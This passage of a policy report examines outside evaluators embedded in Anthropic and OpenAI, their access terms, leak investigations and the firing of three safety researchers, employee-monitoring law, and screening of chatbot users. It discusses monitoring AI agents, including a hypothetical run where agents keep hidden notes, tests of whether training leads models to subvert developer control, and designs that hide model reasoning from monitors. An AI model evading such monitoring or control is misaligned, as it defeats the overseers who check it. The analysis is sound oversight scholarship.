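Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to count as an independent check on the company.

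### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's risk-assessment teams | Selected models and training checkpoints, with relevant code, data and training records | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
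| Exclusions | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; OpenAI may also withhold material on grounds of feasibility, security or intellectual property | Anything beyond the agreed material, unless OpenAI grants a request |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
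| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports with Apollo's own conclusions | Transluce controls the report but may not publish results about internal-only models |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories defined in advance; METR may say whether it thinks a redaction justified | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |
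| Staff interviews | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the exclusions | Only authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Transluce has announced no specific rule |

Anthropic's agreement mostly lists what METR may not see, while OpenAI's agreements list what the evaluators may see. Suppose each company found the agents' notes from the hypothetical training run. At Anthropic, an engineer could mention the notes to someone from METR, who could immediately ask to read them. At OpenAI, Transluce could request the notes, but the company would decide whether to share them. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to report which requests OpenAI refused. Even if OpenAI shared the notes, Transluce could not publish results about a model used only inside the company. It would give its complete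 findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It expects to negotiate a broader assessment for early 2027.

METR may do better at OpenAI than Transluce. It can set its own priorities and decide which experiments to try, within the chosen training run and the agreed access. It would probably find a folder like the one in the example if the folder belonged to the largest run, but the first phase would not cover a smaller run.

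Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to measure whether a new model architecture makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor. METR can test the finished model for this, but under Anthropic's exclusions, the company's staff may not explain the design that caused the change. None of the three reported exclusions covers employees' personal information, although METR may be reading employees' messages. Anthropic agreed to the arrangement, but its employees did not sign it individually.

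Few evaluators will get METR's terms. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

- In the lowest tier, an evaluator investigates a narrow subject and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in this tier and is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.
- In the middle tier, an evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may still redact, and the evaluator may criticise the redactions publicly.
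- In the top tier, which only METR occupies, the evaluator has similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

Anthropic told Reuters that new evaluators must at first get its approval to publish, while they learn how its models work and build a relationship with the company. An inexperienced team's first report could easily contain mistakes or secrets, but Anthropic could correct the mistakes and redact the secrets without having the power to block the whole report. The tiers also reward evaluators whom Anthropic trusts, which gives an evaluator hoping to move up a tier a reason to soften its criticism.

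### Publishing what employees say

Apollo may not publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitoring tool for a week to save computing power. Apollo could ask OpenAI to attest to this, or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If the records were unavailable and OpenAI refused, Apollo could say publicly that OpenAI had declined to give an attestation and explain how that limited its conclusions, but it could not report the engineer's claim.

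The rule has a reasonable purpose. Engineers misremember events and repeat rumours, and a report based on one person's account could be unfair to colleagues who remember them differently. Journalists and auditors seek confirmation for the same reason.

But the rule gives OpenAI the most control where the records are poorest, and the Hugging Face inquiry showed that records can have large gaps. A request for an attestation may also reveal who talked. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, so it may have only a few people to consider when guessing the source. OpenAI has dismissed three researchers over their handling of information, and the risk of being identified might be enough to keep others quiet.

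METR's proposal for private interviews would protect employees better, as long as the company did not learn who said what. The evaluator could still look for a second source before publishing. An attestation rule could work alongside private interviews if OpenAI had to give a reason for each refusal.

### GovAI's seven design questions

Charnock and most of the co-authors work at GovAI, an organisation that studies how to govern AI. Their paper divides the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions.

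| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | At least all three |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | The same access as internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
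| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after certain events, or unannounced | Standing presence, with extra inquiries after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
| What does the public learn? | Nothing, a statement, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
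| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually government if these fail |

The argument for continuous assessment is that a developer may alter its monitoring every few weeks, so a finding from March can be out of date by May. An evaluator who stays can check whether a repair still works after the next change. If something goes wrong, the evaluator already has a laptop, a contract and some knowledge of the systems. METR and Redwood had to learn much of what they knew about OpenAI's systems during their six days there.

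Whether an evaluator can find the agents' notes also depends on when the evaluator has access. If the notes stay in the folder for four weeks at some random point in the year, a six-week pilot has about a 19% chance (10 in 52) of overlapping with them, and a four-month pilot has about a 40% chance. An evaluator with standing access would be present during those four weeks, but would still have to learn about the folder.

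A longer stay also gives an evaluator more time to make friends at the company and get used to its habits. An organisation could rotate its staff, but each new person would need months to learn the systems. Charnock and colleagues say little about this trade-off, which seems a gap in an otherwise careful proposal.

Quarterly reports are too slow for some dangers. The hypothetical eight-week run could end before the next report came out. An evaluator who thought the notes were dangerous would need to reach someone that week who had the power to pause the run. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and its Safety and Security Committee. But this does little to protect the public if they decide to continue despite the warning, which is why Charnock and colleagues want governments to become the last resort.

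### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic asks evaluators to have expertise and independence, which includes holding no shares in the company they evaluate. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports Anthropic's other two conditions, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

METR takes no money for its risk assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it free access to their models. Transluce is also working at OpenAI without pay. The financial independence of Accenture, the consulting firm, is harder to judge. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* announced that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, would evaluate Anthropic's models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least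 $1 billion in this work over five years.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture and that it admitted in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Tom's Guide notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture employees writing a harsh report would know that their colleagues could lose deals over it, even though the company is large enough to survive a quarrel with one partner.

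Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time.

METR's published work gives some reason to doubt the harsher version of this argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February and judged that its section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

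A later review concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public could read METR's verdict but not much of the evidence for it.

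These are real criticisms of a company that METR depends on for access. They caused Anthropic some embarrassment but did not stop a product launch. Nobody yet knows what either side would do if METR concluded that Anthropic should stop a valuable training run.

The simplest way to make evaluators more independent would be to have someone other than the developer choose them. A government agency or a fund that several companies paid into could pick the evaluator and set the fee. The European Commission can already appoint experts whom the developer cannot veto. This approach would need more qualified evaluators than exist today.

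### Small teams in large companies

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, welcomed METR's access but warned that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He pointed out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and could spend most of their time keeping up with them.

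Six people cannot read everything, but they can still do useful work if they choose well and explain what they left out. OpenAI's agreements are narrower, which is an advantage for a small team. Apollo's six people will test four stated claims, including whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, and they may reach a firmer answer on those claims than they could on the safety of a whole company. But readers may mistake a good result on the four claims for approval of everything else.

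Embedding evaluators in AI companies also takes people from other work. Few organisations can do it, and Charnock and colleagues expect some of them to move staff away from research and pre-release model testing. More funding could pay for training more evaluators, but that will take years.

Even a large team would have trouble predicting how a model will behave in a new situation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings of the test (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators working inside a company can see how employees use the model, which helps with part of this problem but not much with uses that nobody has tried yet.

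### Limits on the evaluators

A developer that lets outside evaluators into its offices has reason to worry about leaks. Charnock and colleagues argue that remote testing is also risky, because the company must send login details over the internet, where thieves may steal them. An evaluator on site can work on a company computer in a locked room. Under a strict contract, the evaluator may be less of a risk than the company's own engineers, who might be free to join a rival soon.

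Other inspectors accept close supervision. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its team gets a lockable office and can read the relevant systems but not change them. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, may go only to agreed "strategic points" within declared facilities, and the country's representatives may accompany them. In patent lawsuits, experts often read a company's source code on a secured computer belonging to the company and may not remove copies.

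These rules suit inspectors who know what they are looking for. A nuclear inspector can check a seal while an official watches, but an AI evaluator may need an engineer to admit that something seems odd, which the engineer is less likely to do while a manager listens. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed having company employees observe the embedded teams. A better compromise would be to record which files evaluators open and let only security staff see the record. The company could then still investigate a leak, but the team being assessed could not follow the inquiry as it developed.

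Transluce can only send people OpenAI approves, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Countries can similarly reject individual nuclear inspectors, partly to protect industrial secrets. A developer could abuse vetting to exclude a critic, so it should have to give the evaluator a reason for each refusal.

The cooling-off rule for senior US bank examiners gives them less reason to be lenient in the hope of a job at a bank they examine. AI companies worry more about evaluators leaving for rivals, but a ban on joining a competitor would still let evaluators take a job at the company they just assessed. A good contract would restrict both moves and pay evaluators during the waiting period, because few specialists would accept an unpaid one.

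The negotiators have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a ban that applied to whole organisations would force it to choose between them. A ban that applied only to individuals would protect secrets without forcing that choice, but it would still make it harder for anyone to notice that a warning sign at one company was routine at another.

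### A safe harbour for uninvited testers

Researchers whom a company has not invited can test its model only through the service that customers use. They may break the company's terms if, for example, they try to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot. The company could then close their accounts or threaten to sue.

In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on third-party AI evaluations. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) reports that many speakers wanted legal and technical protections for outside evaluators, known as safe harbours. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow agreed rules. A technical safe harbour would prevent the company from closing their accounts for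 this testing. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) adds that Deb Raji, an auditor and researcher, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the main barriers to AI audits.

Many software companies already do something similar by publishing rules for reporting security flaws, and some pay the people who find them. Casey Ellis, who founded a company that runs such programmes, thought finding flaws in AI systems was very similar to finding them in other software. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence thought it was harder, because AI systems behave unpredictably and it is difficult to trace how they cause harm.

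The hardest cases are tests that resemble theft. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, told the workshop about attacks that made a model reveal personal information from its training data, and others that extracted parts of a commercial model. A rival could use the same methods, so a safe harbour would need conditions that a company can check, such as taking no more data than the test requires and reporting the flaw privately before publishing it.

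No safe harbour would have let an outsider find the agents' notes in the hypothetical run, because the folder was never part of a public service. The advantage of a safe harbour is that the company does not pick the testers. Researchers who test through ordinary accounts can also publish damaging results without risking a position inside the company.

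## How AI companies monitor their own staff

Employees are often the first to notice a danger inside an AI company, so outside evaluators depend on them. Employees are also well placed to steal the company's secrets. A company that monitors its staff to prevent theft will therefore monitor some of the people whose warnings it needs.

### What an insider could take

A model's weights are probably the most valuable thing an employee could steal. Anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it, and can try to remove its safeguards. Other secrets are much smaller, such as a change to a model's design that a researcher could explain in a conversation. Employees may also misuse unreleased models, which can lack restrictions that the company adds for the public.

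Some insiders may be working for someone else. In 2024, the US Justice Department charged a Google software engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about AI while secretly working for companies based in China. According to the indictment, he pasted material from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned the engineer's badge at an office door while the engineer was abroad. If these allegations are true, he evaded Google's file monitoring and entry records with simple methods.

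Companies also worry about the press. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* describes an early 2024 advertisement in which OpenAI sought an "insider risk investigator" to analyse unusual activity. That spring the company dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, but Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* said it was unclear what they had allegedly disclosed. One of them said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

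### Logs, compartments and AI searches

An access log records who opened a file and when. Data-loss software checks outgoing uploads and emails for protected material. Compartmentalization restricts information about a project to the people working on it, which gives the company fewer people to watch and fewer suspects after a leak. It also leaves fewer employees able to notice if the project is dangerous.

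Before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, some OpenAI employees warned managers and the board that anyone with access to the source code could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, which relays an NDTV report based on five sources, also includes OpenAI's reply that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate, strictly controlled repositories.

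Anthropic published some of its measures in May 2025, when it introduced a stricter security standard called ASL-3. Two people had to approve access to model weights, and the company limited how much data could leave the systems holding them. However, Anthropic did not claim that the standard would stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a foreign state.

Limits on outgoing data protect model weights well because the files are large. If a model's weights take up one terabyte and only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the servers, a thief needs 100 days to copy them. The company can enforce this limit without reading anybody's messages. But the limit doesn't protect a design idea that fits in a paragraph, so companies that want to trace a leaked idea examine their employees' conversations.

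OpenAI reportedly uses a special version of ChatGPT to find the sources of leaks to the press. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT to hunt down internal* summarises a report by The Information, a technology news site, which cited one person familiar with the matter. When an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the tool, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool looks for files or channels containing the same information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

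A list of people with access can easily mislead an investigator. Suppose an article reveals two secrets. Forty employees have read the document that contains the first, 30 belong to the Slack channel where colleagues discussed the second, and five are in both groups. The tool would draw attention to those five. But the reporter may have learned the secrets from two different people, neither among the five, or from someone who overheard a conversation that left no record.

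The published article shows that somebody probably broke a rule, but the tool searches everyone's messages without evidence against any particular employee. This resembles bulk collection, which means gathering data on a whole population, most of whom are suspected of nothing, and searching it afterwards.

### A recorder behind a television

The hidden recording device that OpenAI found in its offices led to a more focused investigation. *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* (Tom's Guide) reports that a security sweep on 30 September 2026 uncovered the device behind a television in a conference room reserved for executives and their assistants. Prosecutors believe an engineer put it there about two days earlier, according to *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested by FBI for planting covert recording device* (CNA). It was built around a $24 circuit board.

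Prosecutors say the engineer had used a company productivity tool to ask where executives met. The room had no camera, so OpenAI installed one, and on 5 October it allegedly recorded him looking behind the television. The same day, staff found a similar device in a bag he had left unattended. He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations. The Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that his lawyer disputes how others have portrayed the case and points out that prosecutors have not accused him of acting as a foreign agent.

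OpenAI did not need to suspect anyone to sweep the room. Once it found the device, it could watch one room and check who had asked about it. The sweep was a good use of routine inspection because it intruded very little on innocent employees and produced specific evidence for the next step.

Prosecutors also cite questions about recording equipment asked from a chatbot account associated with the engineer's wife, but this evidence is harder to judge because they have not identified the chatbot. Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee* quotes Adam Pilton, a security adviser, who thinks that humans did most of the investigating and that OpenAI could easily read an employee's stored chats, depending on the settings. If the chatbot was ChatGPT, OpenAI held the messages because it provided a service to a customer. A purpose limitation would restrict when its security team could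 use them to investigate a member of that customer's family.

### The Astra leak and the three dismissals

The other investigation that autumn concerned the design of OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. People can read this text, called a chain of thought, to check what a model is planning. In summer 2026, some AI researchers feared that companies would adopt designs that reason for longer while writing down less. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs.

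Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher at OpenAI, posted a link to the proposal in a Slack channel with about two dozen colleagues, including the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and then wrote a similar proposal with others at OpenAI. Balesni told the Wall Street Journal that he had OpenAI's permission to discuss the matter with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets before sharing the text. His colleague Tomek Korbak also had reason to talk to Greenblatt, because Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. They communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

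On 1 September, The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI opened an investigation into the leak. Its security team called in people including the safety researchers Balesni, Korbak and Jasmine Wang, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. They found that some of the three had set Signal to delete messages automatically after a certain time.

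About a week later, on 1 October according to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. OpenAI had found the recording device the day before, so it cannot have been the reason for the earlier requests to unlock phones.

OpenAI says it dismissed the researchers for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, and that their safety concerns played no part. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says its investigation found a serious breach of trust beyond the events in the researchers' public letter. It adds that it is very forgiving of good-faith mistakes and usually keeps employment matters private. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, OpenAI told NPR that the three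 had broken policies more than once and the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they were not the source of the article and do not know who was. They argue that they had no motive, because the article undermined their effort to get companies to agree on limits. Korbak says OpenAI told him only verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong. He told the Associated Press (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), and wrote in a public post, that talking to METR was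 his job. Greenblatt also denies leaking to reporters.

Wang says OpenAI told her it dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. She had asked for its removal nearly a year earlier, but the IT department had not acted, and her phone showed both inboxes together. She says that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company thinks Wang did wrong.

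The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI may have proof of misconduct that it cannot publish without revealing more secrets or exposing former employees' private affairs. The researchers have an interest in defending their reputations, but they have given specific explanations that OpenAI could answer, and the company has mostly replied in general terms.

### Who judged the suspicion

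Even if OpenAI is right about the misconduct, its investigation shows that requiring suspicion before investigating does little on its own to protect employees. The article gave OpenAI some reason to suspect a leak, but the company judged the evidence itself, even though the leak had harmed it. In the US Supreme Court's inspection cases, a business could usually ask a judge or another neutral official to review the search.

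The public evidence against particular employees also seems thin. Contact with Greenblatt may look suspicious if investigators think he is the leaker. But at least one of the three had to talk to him for work, so contact alone could not distinguish a leaker from an employee doing his job.

The disappearing messages had a similar weakness as evidence. Suppose investigators think there is a 10% chance that a certain safety researcher leaked a secret, and that 80% of leakers and 60% of innocent researchers use disappearing messages. Finding the setting switched on would raise the probability of guilt to only about 13%. Korbak says that people throughout Silicon Valley treat the setting as basic good security practice. If he is right, the setting is very weak evidence of a leak.

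OpenAI can reasonably reply that disappearing messages prevent an employer from checking whether anyone shared a secret, and that a company can insist on holding sensitive conversations on a channel that keeps records. But breaking a rule about communication does not make someone a leaker. An investigation prompted by a serious suspicion can end in punishment for a lesser breach found along the way. The written policy is therefore very important, because employees need to know beforehand which channels they may use. Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still developing its policies for working with outsiders during the Hugging Face inquiry, but the company calls its policies clear.

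Investigators were reportedly looking for conversations with one person, but an unlocked phone can also contain medical records, family photographs and messages to a lawyer. An employee who hands one over has to trust the investigator not to look at anything else, and an employee who refuses may seem to be admitting guilt.

The three had few ways to challenge the result. They say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation or asked them about a rumour concerning a board-level memo. Members of Congress could publicise the dismissals but not reverse them. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they requested answers by 13 November.

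### What US and European law protects

The Fourth Amendment does not restrict private employers. Employment in California is also usually "at will", so a company can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. Most limits on employee monitoring therefore come from other laws.

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees, other than supervisors, who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. An employer may not spy on this activity or give the impression of doing so. In 2022, the general counsel of the agency that enforces the act proposed treating intrusive electronic monitoring as presumptively illegal if it would tend to deter a reasonable employee from protected activity. Her successor withdrew the proposal in 2025. OpenAI employees who discussed the phone searches with one another would have a good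 claim to protection. Employees worried mainly about a model's danger to the public would have a weaker one, because that danger is not clearly a working condition.

California protects personal accounts more directly. Section 980 of its Labor Code generally bars employers from asking staff to reveal personal social media, which the statute defines to include text and instant messages. Employers may still request material they reasonably believe is relevant to an investigation of misconduct or lawbreaking, but they may use it only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

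OpenAI would probably rely on this exception for the Signal chats with Greenblatt, but would find it harder to justify searching unrelated conversations. The exception requires suspicion and limits the purpose of the search, but the employer initially decides whether the material is relevant. An employee who disagrees has to go to court afterwards, and may have lost their job by then.

California's SB 53 protects employees who report dangers if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal,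 the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

In the hypothetical training run, an engineer who is worried about the agents' notes might be protected if she reports them, depending on her job. If she assesses safety, SB 53 could protect a report to her manager, even though the notes break no rule. If she works on making training faster, SB 53 probably does not cover her. California's general whistleblower law covers all employees, but it mostly protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and the notes are lawful. She therefore has the least protection when she warns about a danger that no regulator has yet written a rule about, which is when her warning would matter most.

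SB 53 also protects reports to only a short list of recipients, which does not include METR, researchers at Redwood or journalists. An employee who speaks to an embedded evaluator therefore relies mainly on company policy and the evaluator's contract for protection. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for safety reports, but an AI tool could probably identify some of the writers by comparing the reports with employees' emails and Slack messages. The channel can be anonymous in practice only if the security team has no access to it.

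Congress has considered wider protection. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI in 2024 after whistleblowers complained to the financial regulator that the company's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. Grassley (2024) feared that the agreements stopped employees from making legally protected reports to the government. In May 2025 he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect reports of security weaknesses and of a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had not broken the law. The bill would protect the training engineer much better than SB 53 does.

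In Europe, the leading case is *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2017. A company had asked an engineer to open a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. It monitored the account for about a week in July 2007, produced a 45-page transcript that included messages to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of company resources. The Court's Grand Chamber found by eleven votes to six that Romania's courts had failed to protect his private life. The company had banned personal use, but those courts had not established whether it had told him beforehand that it might read his messages.

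The judges told national courts to consider whether the employee had notice, how intrusive the monitoring was, what legitimate reason the employer had, whether a milder method would have worked, what happened to the employee as a result, and what safeguards existed. A leak of model designs would easily count as a legitimate reason. OpenAI would find it harder to justify access to unlocked phones instead of, for example, asking each researcher to show one conversation in front of a witness. The ruling does not apply in California, but courts in Council of Europe countries must take it into account in cases about private employers monitoring staff.

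### How monitoring affects work

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, although employers often hope it will do so as well as prevent misconduct. The study combined 94 independent samples with 23,461 participants. Monitoring increased stress, and workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them more openly and less invasively.

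A separate meta-analysis of 70 samples by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found effectively no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01). Monitoring correlated weakly with more stress (0.11), lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and more harmful conduct at work (0.09). The last result matters to an AI company that monitors staff to prevent harmful conduct. However, the studies dealt mostly with checks on productivity, and a security log that nobody reads without a reason may affect people differently.

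Ethan Bernstein's *The Transparency Paradox* (2012) describes an experiment at a mobile-phone factory in China that suggests one reason why close observation can fail. Bernstein, of Harvard Business School, sent students to work undercover on the production lines. They found that workers had invented faster methods but hid them when managers walked past, because explaining an unapproved method took time and could cause trouble. Bernstein then put curtains around four of the factory's 32 lines. Over the following months, output on those lines was 10 to 15% higher than on the others.

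In Bernstein's study, only a few lines in a single factory had curtains, and assembling phones is very different from AI research. But managers could still count finished phones and defects, and the curtains hid only how the workers assembled the phones. An AI company could similarly record every access to model weights but not monitor researchers' conversations unless it had evidence against someone.

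None of these studies measured whether employees stopped reporting dangers. Researchers call it a chilling effect when people give up lawful conduct because they think someone is watching. Wang fears that employees will be too frightened to tell auditors what is happening, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. OpenAI could test this by comparing how often staff contacted evaluators or used the internal reporting channel before and after October. A sharp fall would support her claim, although a change in the evaluators' work could also cause one.

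### Secrets and warnings

A leak can damage safety as well as profits. If rivals learn that a less readable design makes models more powerful, they may rush to copy it. Pachocki worried publicly about such a race, and Korbak and colleagues complained that the article had made their work harder. A safety researcher can therefore want a company to keep the design secret and still object to the methods it uses to find the leaker.

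Warnings from staff can also fail even when the company doesn't punish the people who give them. According to Constantin, Casar's letter cites a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, they reportedly told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. Employees who get that answer may reasonably want to talk to someone outside the company, and strict monitoring of staff makes that riskier.

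Companies can protect model weights with download limits and two-person approval, which have little effect on employees' conversations with outsiders. Design ideas are harder to protect, because a company can trace them only by examining whom its employees talk to. The employees with the most outside contacts include those who work with evaluators. Reading their messages is likely to deter many legitimate conversations for each leak it finds, and a careful leaker can meet a reporter in person instead.

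Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. The company could name the evaluators, supply an encrypted channel that keeps records, and list the subjects staff may not discuss. Employees would know what was allowed, and investigators would have a more reliable sign of misconduct than a phone's privacy setting. However, the rules would have to allow for unexpected dangers, including those involving a prohibited subject, such as a model's architecture.

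## Monitoring deployed AI systems and their users

AI companies check their customers' conversations for misuse even when they have no reason to suspect anyone. Nearly all of what they check is lawful, and much of it is more private than work messages, because people ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and failing marriages. Software checks the conversations first, employees read some of what it flags, and the companies report a few of those cases to the police.

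### From an automated scan to the police

Suppose a novelist with no intention of hurting anyone asks ChatGPT to help her write a scene in which a teenager plans to attack a school. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what could happen to her conversation.

Automated systems check users' messages and behaviour for possible violations of OpenAI's rules. Some are classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "violent" or "harmless". Others compare files with known illegal ones. The novelist should assume that software has examined everything she typed, but no person has seen it yet.

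If the software flags the scene, a trained reviewer reads it along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the writer's behaviour over time. The context should help her, since earlier chapters would show that she is writing fiction. But a single flag may also lead a stranger to read much more than the flagged passage. The reviewer may dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on. A ban can extend to the writer's other accounts, and she can appeal it.

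OpenAI investigates a small number of cases more deeply because they may involve serious real-world harm. Investigators rate the risk against structured criteria, and mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company tells the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI, citing privacy, did not refer self-harm cases to the police, and the company's 2026 policy still mentions the police only for harm to others. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may alert the parent to signs of acute distress, but the parent can't read the conversation.

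OpenAI's account gives no figures for how many conversations reach each stage. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports a figure from Anthropic, whose safeguards on Claude Fable 5 send fewer than 5% of sessions to a less capable model. Software does this rerouting, and a person does not necessarily read the rerouted sessions.

Invented numbers can show roughly how each stage reduces the number of conversations. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations involve someone preparing real violence. The software flags 90% of those 100 and 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers send investigators 80% of the dangerous conversations they read and 1% of the harmless ones. Investigators then refer 75% of the dangerous cases they receive and 5% of the harmless ones to the police.

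| Stage | Who sees the conversation | Harmless conversations | Dangerous conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated scan | Software only | 9,999,900 | 100 |
| First review | Trained reviewers | About 10,000 | 90 |
| Deeper investigation | Investigators and outside experts | 100 | 72 |
| Referral | Police | 5 | 54 |

In this example, reviewers read only one in a thousand harmless conversations, but 99% of what they read is harmless. Five of the 59 reports to the police are about people who were never going to hurt anybody, and armed officers may come to their homes.

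### Why the search begins with everyone

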